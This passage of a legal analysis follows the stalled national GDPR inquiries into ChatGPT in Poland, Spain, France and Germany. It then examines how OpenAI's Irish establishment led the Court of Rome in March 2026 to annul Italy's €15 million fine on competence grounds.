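UODO announced on 20 September 2023 that it was handling the complaint. In the announcement, *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023), UODO's then president, Jan Nowak, said that the case "involves the breach of a number of data protection provisions". Although worded like a finding, his statement came before UODO had questioned OpenAI, and the rest of the announcement attributes the accusations to the complainant. UODO expected difficult proceedings because the company was outside the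 EU and the technology was new. Its deputy president, Jakub Groszkowski, said that the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's "systemic approach" to European data protection principles. UODO planned to examine these doubts mainly under the duty to build data protection into a product's design. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

Two months later, on 24 November, Gawronski (2023), in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*, narrowed the case to three issues: data protection by design, the right to correction where a model has learned from the data, and the duty to inform people about training. He suggested what UODO should ask OpenAI:

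- Does its impact assessment cover the risk that ChatGPT invents facts about people?
- Has it studied how it could correct personal data, and has it tried to build a technical solution, such as a correction module, an output filter or machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model)?
- What does it do once it learns that ChatGPT is producing a false statement about someone?
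- If it cannot correct the statement, does it tell the person when and why?

These are good questions because OpenAI's answers could count against it even if correction was impossible. Article 25 takes account of the state of the art and cost, so a company that had looked for a solution and documented its failure would be in a much better position than one that had never looked. Olejnik similarly acknowledged that a tool for removing or correcting data in a trained model might not exist yet, and asked whether anyone was working on one.

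Gawronski pointed to Google's chatbot Bard to show that more was possible. At a user's request, Bard could check its answers against Google's search results and indicate how reliable they were. But such a check only flags doubtful text, so it is closer to the warnings that the taskforce later judged insufficient than to a correction. The letter also cited an October 2023 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 data protection and privacy regulators, which recommended filters on the inputs and outputs of such systems.

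Gawronski wrote that Olejnik cared more about improving how OpenAI handled data in future than about findings on past violations. That made the complaint relevant to far more people than one researcher. It may also have made the case harder for Poland to keep, because three months later OpenAI came under the one-stop-shop and Ireland became responsible for ongoing infringements.

In May 2025, UODO's president, by then Mirosław Wróblewski, said in an interview that OpenAI would learn in the coming weeks whether it had violated EU data protection rules (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). Ten months later, UODO had still not published a decision.

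In January 2026 UODO's bulletin interviewed Wróblewski about his first two years in office (Witowski, *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, 2026). Asked about important cases, he named a ban on fraudulent Meta advertisements that used the images of two well-known Poles, and court rulings on banks that kept the data of former or would-be customers. He did not name OpenAI. He also said that complaints to UODO had risen from just under 7,000 in 2023 to almost 13,000 in 2025, and regretted that neither the state nor his office could keep up with the newest technologies. The heavier workload may have slowed the OpenAI case, but it does not explain what happened to a decision that was supposedly weeks away.

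No Polish decision has come to light since. Skowron (2026) wrote in *RODO zabija rozwój AI?*, a July article in the Polish magazine *Wprost*, that UODO had been failing to cope with the errors of algorithms for three years. That period matches the time since Olejnik's complaint, but the remark is too general to establish where the case stands.

### Spain

The AEPD, the Spanish authority, opened its inquiry in April 2023 on its own initiative, so there was no complainant like Olejnik who could publish the correspondence and press for an answer. Article 78 of the GDPR allows complainants to go to court if the authority does not handle their complaint or does not update them within three months on its progress or outcome. This right does not cover inquiries that an authority starts itself.

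Neither the inquiry nor the Polish case had produced a published final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### France

The French authority, the CNIL, received at least five complaints about ChatGPT. The best-documented part of its response is guidance for the whole industry. On 16 May 2023 it published a four-part action plan on AI, and on 16 October it opened a public consultation on seven instruction sheets about developing AI systems.

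Gawronski used the sheets to support Olejnik's case. In them, the CNIL identified false content about a real person as a significant risk of AI systems, particularly generative ones, because it can damage that person's reputation. It advised developers to cover this risk in an impact assessment and to consider measures such as machine unlearning. It also told them to choose the system architecture that best protects people's rights.

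This advice is close to what Olejnik wanted from OpenAI, but the sheets came out almost a year after ChatGPT's launch and were still a draft. They could help a company design its next model, but they did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law with a product already in use. A decision on the complaints would have had to settle that, and the CNIL had not published one by March 2026.

### Germany

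In Germany, the authorities of several states opened investigations. Hesse's data protection commissioner first wrote to OpenAI in April 2023 because it was unclear for what purposes ChatGPT processed data and where its knowledge came from. The commissioner decided that OpenAI's answers were not enough for a thorough examination, and in October announced another 79 questions.

Gawronski reports that the second round mainly covered whether OpenAI could lawfully collect data in bulk to train language models, and whether people could have their data corrected or erased and find out how OpenAI used it. The Hesse commissioner considered it questionable whether people could exercise these rights at all with ChatGPT. He reached this problem by asking about the system as a whole, while Olejnik inferred a systemic fault from one wrong paper title.

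Hesse said it was working with other national authorities and EU bodies, but the investigations still overlapped heavily. In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI faced a second set of questions from Italy, 79 questions from Hesse and a newly announced case in Poland, all partly about the same matters. This lends some support to OpenAI's later complaint to the Garante about having to answer many authorities at once. The duplication would have been worthwhile for the authorities if it had led to decisions that others could build on, but none of the German states had published a decision by March 2026.

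### Decisions that did not appear

Poland may not have been the only country close to issuing a decision. In the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the author recalls a call shortly after the Italian fine in which a representative of another authority announced that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear soon. The author does not name the country. If it was Poland, Wróblewski's statement of May 2025 was the second time the same decision was said to be imminent.

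The article offers two possible explanations for the silence. OpenAI's move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several of the national investigations, or authorities may have become reluctant to act while governments on both sides of the Atlantic worried about harming innovation. The article gives no direct evidence for the second, political explanation. The first has a basis in the taskforce's report, which said that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the lead authority. OpenAI's inability to correct its model, the central problem in the Polish case and in Hesse's second questionnaire, is an obvious candidate for such a transfer.

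But the move to Ireland can't be the whole explanation. The Garante kept and decided its charges about ChatGPT's first months, which came before the move. Other authorities could in principle have done the same, for instance over what OpenAI told people before March 2023. The privacy organisation noyb's Austrian complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy was different, because OpenAI already had its Irish establishment when noyb filed it in April 2024.

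## OpenAI's move to Ireland and the annulment of the Italian fine

### The recognition of OpenAI Ireland

OpenAI incorporated a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT data leak and six days before the Italian emergency order. For almost eleven months, this did not change who could investigate the company. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that incorporation under company law does not by itself create an establishment under EU data protection law, which requires real activity through stable arrangements.

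On 15 February 2024 the DPC notified OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment. OpenAI told the Garante that from that day OpenAI Ireland provided ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, and that those users had their contracts with it. The DPC became the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing.

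Neither OpenAI nor the Garante disputed this for new cases, but they disagreed about cases that other authorities had already opened. The Garante had brought its charges only twenty days before the recognition, and OpenAI's deadline to respond had not yet passed, so the Garante could not have reached a fair decision before the DPC took over.

### Two rules for unfinished cases

Article 55 GDPR made the Garante competent in Italy until 15 February 2024. The Garante reasoned that it kept this competence over infringements that had ended by then, and had to pass on only those that were still continuing. It accepted that two authorities might then fine OpenAI for different infringements, as long as the fines remained proportionate.

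On this basis, the Garante kept five charges. It dated the infringements on legal basis, transparency and age checks to ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, the failure to report the leak to 23 March 2023, and the failed information campaign to 15 May 2023. It referred the accuracy charge, and the question of whether legitimate interest could justify training, to the Irish regulator.

OpenAI argued that an authority that had not yet reached a final decision had to transfer the whole case to the lead authority, whatever kind of infringement it concerned. It also argued that the Garante's distinction between kinds of infringement had no basis in Articles 55 and 56 and left authorities too much discretion in classifying them.

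The Garante's decision lends some support to the complaint about discretion. The Garante classed the transparency and age-check infringements as completed on launch day, but treated them as having lasted four months when it calculated the fine. Either way, they had ended well before February 2024, so the Garante would have kept jurisdiction over them under its own rule. But an authority has considerable influence over its own competence if it can describe the same privacy policy as either a single failure or a lasting one. In its appeal, OpenAI also argued that the infringements were continuing by the decision's own description, and therefore belonged in Ireland even under the Garante's rule.

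### Opinion 8/2019

The GDPR has no rule for a company that gains an EU establishment mid-case, so both sides relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The French and Swedish authorities had asked the board when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several possible moments, including the arrival of a complaint, the start of an investigation and the final decision, which the EDPB chose.

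The EDPB passage that best supports OpenAI's position concerns companies that move into the European Economic Area from outside it. The EDPB wrote that "every pending proceeding" will move to the authority of the country where the company has its new establishment, and will continue there. It made no exception for infringements that had already ended.

The passage that best supports the Garante is paragraph 16 of the EDPB's Opinion, which covers its scope. The EDPB wrote there that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", because a change of establishment can affect a case only if the infringement goes on for some time. A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. The Garante treated both as continuing under its rule and concluded that the duty to transfer cases covered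 only these infringements.

The Garante also pointed out that, according to the EDPB, a change of lead authority does not retroactively invalidate the earlier authority's actions. This protects the 2023 emergency order and the evidence the Garante had gathered, which the DPC could use, but not the fine, because the Garante imposed it almost nine months after the change.

In a footnote to its May 2024 report, the taskforce remarked that pending cases about continuing infringements should go to the lead authority. This remark is more useful to the Garante. The national authorities were writing about OpenAI and mentioned only continuing infringements, but they did not write that each authority could keep cases about other infringements.

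### The leak under both rules

The unreported leak of March 2023 shows how far apart the two rules are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | The leak |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports it to the DPC but not to the Garante, and the 72-hour deadline ends |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates its Irish subsidiary |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
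| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts its decision |

Under the Garante's rule, the infringement was complete when the reporting deadline passed on 23 March 2023, so Italy could fine OpenAI for it at any later time. Even if a failure to report continues until the company sends the report, the infringement was over long before February 2024, because the Garante knew about the leak by the end of March 2023 and OpenAI answered its questions in May.

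Under OpenAI's rule, the Garante had to send the case to the DPC in Dublin because it had not decided it by 15 February 2024. The date of 23 March does not affect this. The DPC would then have to judge whether OpenAI broke the law by reporting the leak only to the DPC. The DPC was not the lead authority when it received the report, and OpenAI gave it further details in April 2023. The Garante does not record the DPC objecting that OpenAI had written to the wrong authority.

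### The Court of Rome's judgment

OpenAI challenged the Italian decision on ten grounds before the Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. OpenAI's filing of the appeal had already automatically suspended the order to run a new information campaign. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

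On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on the first ground, the Garante's lack of competence. The judge acknowledged that the Opinion is not binding legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR. On this reading, the Garante had lawfully opened its sanction proceedings in January 2024 but should have transferred them as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland.

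In paragraph 16 of its Opinion, the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly" concern continuing infringements. The judge reasoned that the EDPB would not have used that word if it had wanted to limit the Opinion to them. The judge read the paragraph as a remark about how often such cases arise, since a company is more likely to move during a case about a long infringement but can also move while an authority is still investigating a finished one.

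This is a natural reading of "mainly", but it does not account for the rest of the sentence. The EDPB wrote that the infringements "need to" have lasted for some time, which sounds like a condition but makes little sense as one, because an investigation can easily outlast the infringement. The EDPB could have avoided the dispute with one clear sentence, but the judge's reading is probably the better one, because it also fits the later passage on "every pending proceeding".

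Using the final decision as the cut-off point is practical because the date of a decision is easy to establish. The judge cited the EDPB's aim of preventing situations in which two authorities, or none, consider themselves responsible. The EDPB's wording does not fit OpenAI's case exactly, because it refers to a final decision by the lead authority, and OpenAI had no lead authority when the Italian case began. The judge applied the same cut-off to a decision by the Garante.

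The judge also objected that the Garante's rule would require a court to classify each infringement before it could know whether the authority had been competent to examine it. Competence is a preliminary matter, so a court should settle it before it looks at the infringements.

This objection is weak for the leak, since a court can easily check that the 72 hours had passed. It is stronger for the legal basis of training. The Garante decided that OpenAI had not identified a basis in time, but left the DPC to decide whether the basis OpenAI later chose was valid. The judge warned of this kind of fragmentation, in which several authorities handle parts of the same case.

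Both sides also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time governs an act. The Garante argued that the relevant time was when the infringements occurred, while OpenAI argued that it was when the final decision was made. The judge considered the principle irrelevant because the GDPR had applied throughout. Only the facts had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU.

The judge checked three exceptions that let another authority act despite the one-stop-shop:

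- Under Article 56(2), an authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there.
- Under Article 66, it can take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights.
- It can act if the lead authority has decided not to handle the case, which the judge took from the EU Court of Justice's *Facebook Ireland* ruling.

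The judge held that none of the exceptions applied but did not discuss them individually. ChatGPT had users all over the EU, and a €15 million fine is not a provisional measure. The Garante's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 was closer to what Article 66 allows, though the Garante did not need an exception then.

The judge found further support in what other authorities had done. Some, which the judgment does not name, had opened cases on the same conduct but gave up their competence after 15 February 2024 and sent the DPC their entire files. This is the best evidence so far that some of the national investigations that never produced a decision passed to the DPC because OpenAI moved to Ireland. It is weaker legal support for OpenAI's rule, because an overworked authority may be glad to hand over a difficult case even if the law does not require it to.

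The judge's last argument is the least convincing. In two earlier rulings, Italy's Court of Cassation had linked the Garante's powers to a company or stable organisation in Italy, and OpenAI had neither. But OpenAI also had neither in January 2024, when the Garante opened its proceedings, and the judge considered that opening lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) nevertheless presents the judgment as part of a "consistent line of case law".

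The judge did not decide OpenAI's nine other grounds, which included its arguments about when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT, each alleged infringement, and the size of the fine. So the court neither confirmed the Garante's findings nor cleared OpenAI. The full reasoning, published on 28 May, shows that the court did not rule on the substance of the Garante's decision, although the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote the day after the ruling that it overturned "the substance". The court also released OpenAI's guarantee and made each side pay its own costs, partly because the legal questions were new.

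### Can Ireland punish what happened before?

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. They argue that the court explained why Italy had lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority derives its competence from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI's conduct around the launch ended before it had an establishment in Ireland, so they doubt that the DPC can punish it. In their view, that would leave no authority able to do so.

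They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot the Garante banned in January 2025, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because it has no EU establishment. Suppose DeepSeek set one up and obtained recognition a month before one of these authorities issued a fine. Under the Court of Rome's rule, that fine would be annulled, and the other authorities would have to give up their cases. If the new lead authority had no power over DeepSeek's earlier conduct, past infringements would go unpunished, though the authority could still act against any that continued.

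The best reply starts from the passage of the Opinion that the judge relied on. The EDPB wrote that a transferred proceeding "will continue" under the new lead authority, which can use the evidence already gathered. That would be pointless if the new authority had no power over the conduct in question. Similarly, when a company moves its main establishment from France to Ireland, Ireland takes over a case about conduct from the French period.

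Christakis and Monga could answer that in the French example there was always a lead authority and only its location changed, whereas OpenAI had none in 2023, and that an EDPB opinion cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR does not. Both points are serious, and the judge did not address them. But Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that Ireland had "no connection" to the conduct when it happened. The DPC, like every other national authority, was competent on its own territory from the day ChatGPT launched, so the gap they describe concerns people in the other countries.

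If the DPC decided not to handle the old infringements, the Garante could use the third exception on the judge's list to argue that it was free to act again. However, refusing a case is not obviously the same as lacking the power to take it, and the judge had no reason to examine the difference.

ADVANT Nctm sees no gap and writes that the case file "merely changes hands". The firm presumes that the DPC will now deal with the alleged infringements, but the court only annulled the decision and did not order the Garante to send the DPC the file. If the DPC takes up the case, the Garante can object to its draft decision but can no longer determine the outcome alone.

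Even without a gap, the judgment gives companies from outside the EU a reason to pay attention to timing. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country, and the speed with which a company obtains recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management". The EDPB foresaw that companies might shop for a convenient authority, and required the establishment to be real and lasting. This rules out an office that exists only on paper, but a company could still open a real one shortly before a fine is due. There is little sign that OpenAI did this, since it had incorporated its Irish company before the Garante took any action against it.

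### Since the judgment

No DPC inquiry into OpenAI has come to light, although the Garante referred part of its case to Ireland in November 2024. Critics doubt that the DPC will be strict. According to the privacy organisation noyb, quoted by PPC Land, the DPC has collected 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large companies. But companies have challenged billions of euros of these fines in court, so the figure is better evidence of slow collection than of how the DPC would judge OpenAI.

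The Garante still acted against other American chatbot companies after the annulment. In July 2026, it fined the US operator of Character.AI, a service where people chat with artificial characters.

PPC Land wrote in June 2026 that the Garante could still take the OpenAI case to the Court of Cassation. No report of an appeal has appeared. An appeal could have effects well beyond Italy, because a country's highest court must normally refer unclear questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Christakis and Monga think the Court of Justice should perhaps decide whether a lead authority's power extends to conduct that ended before the company had an EU establishment. Unlike the judgment by a single judge in Rome, its answer would bind the DPC and every other authority.
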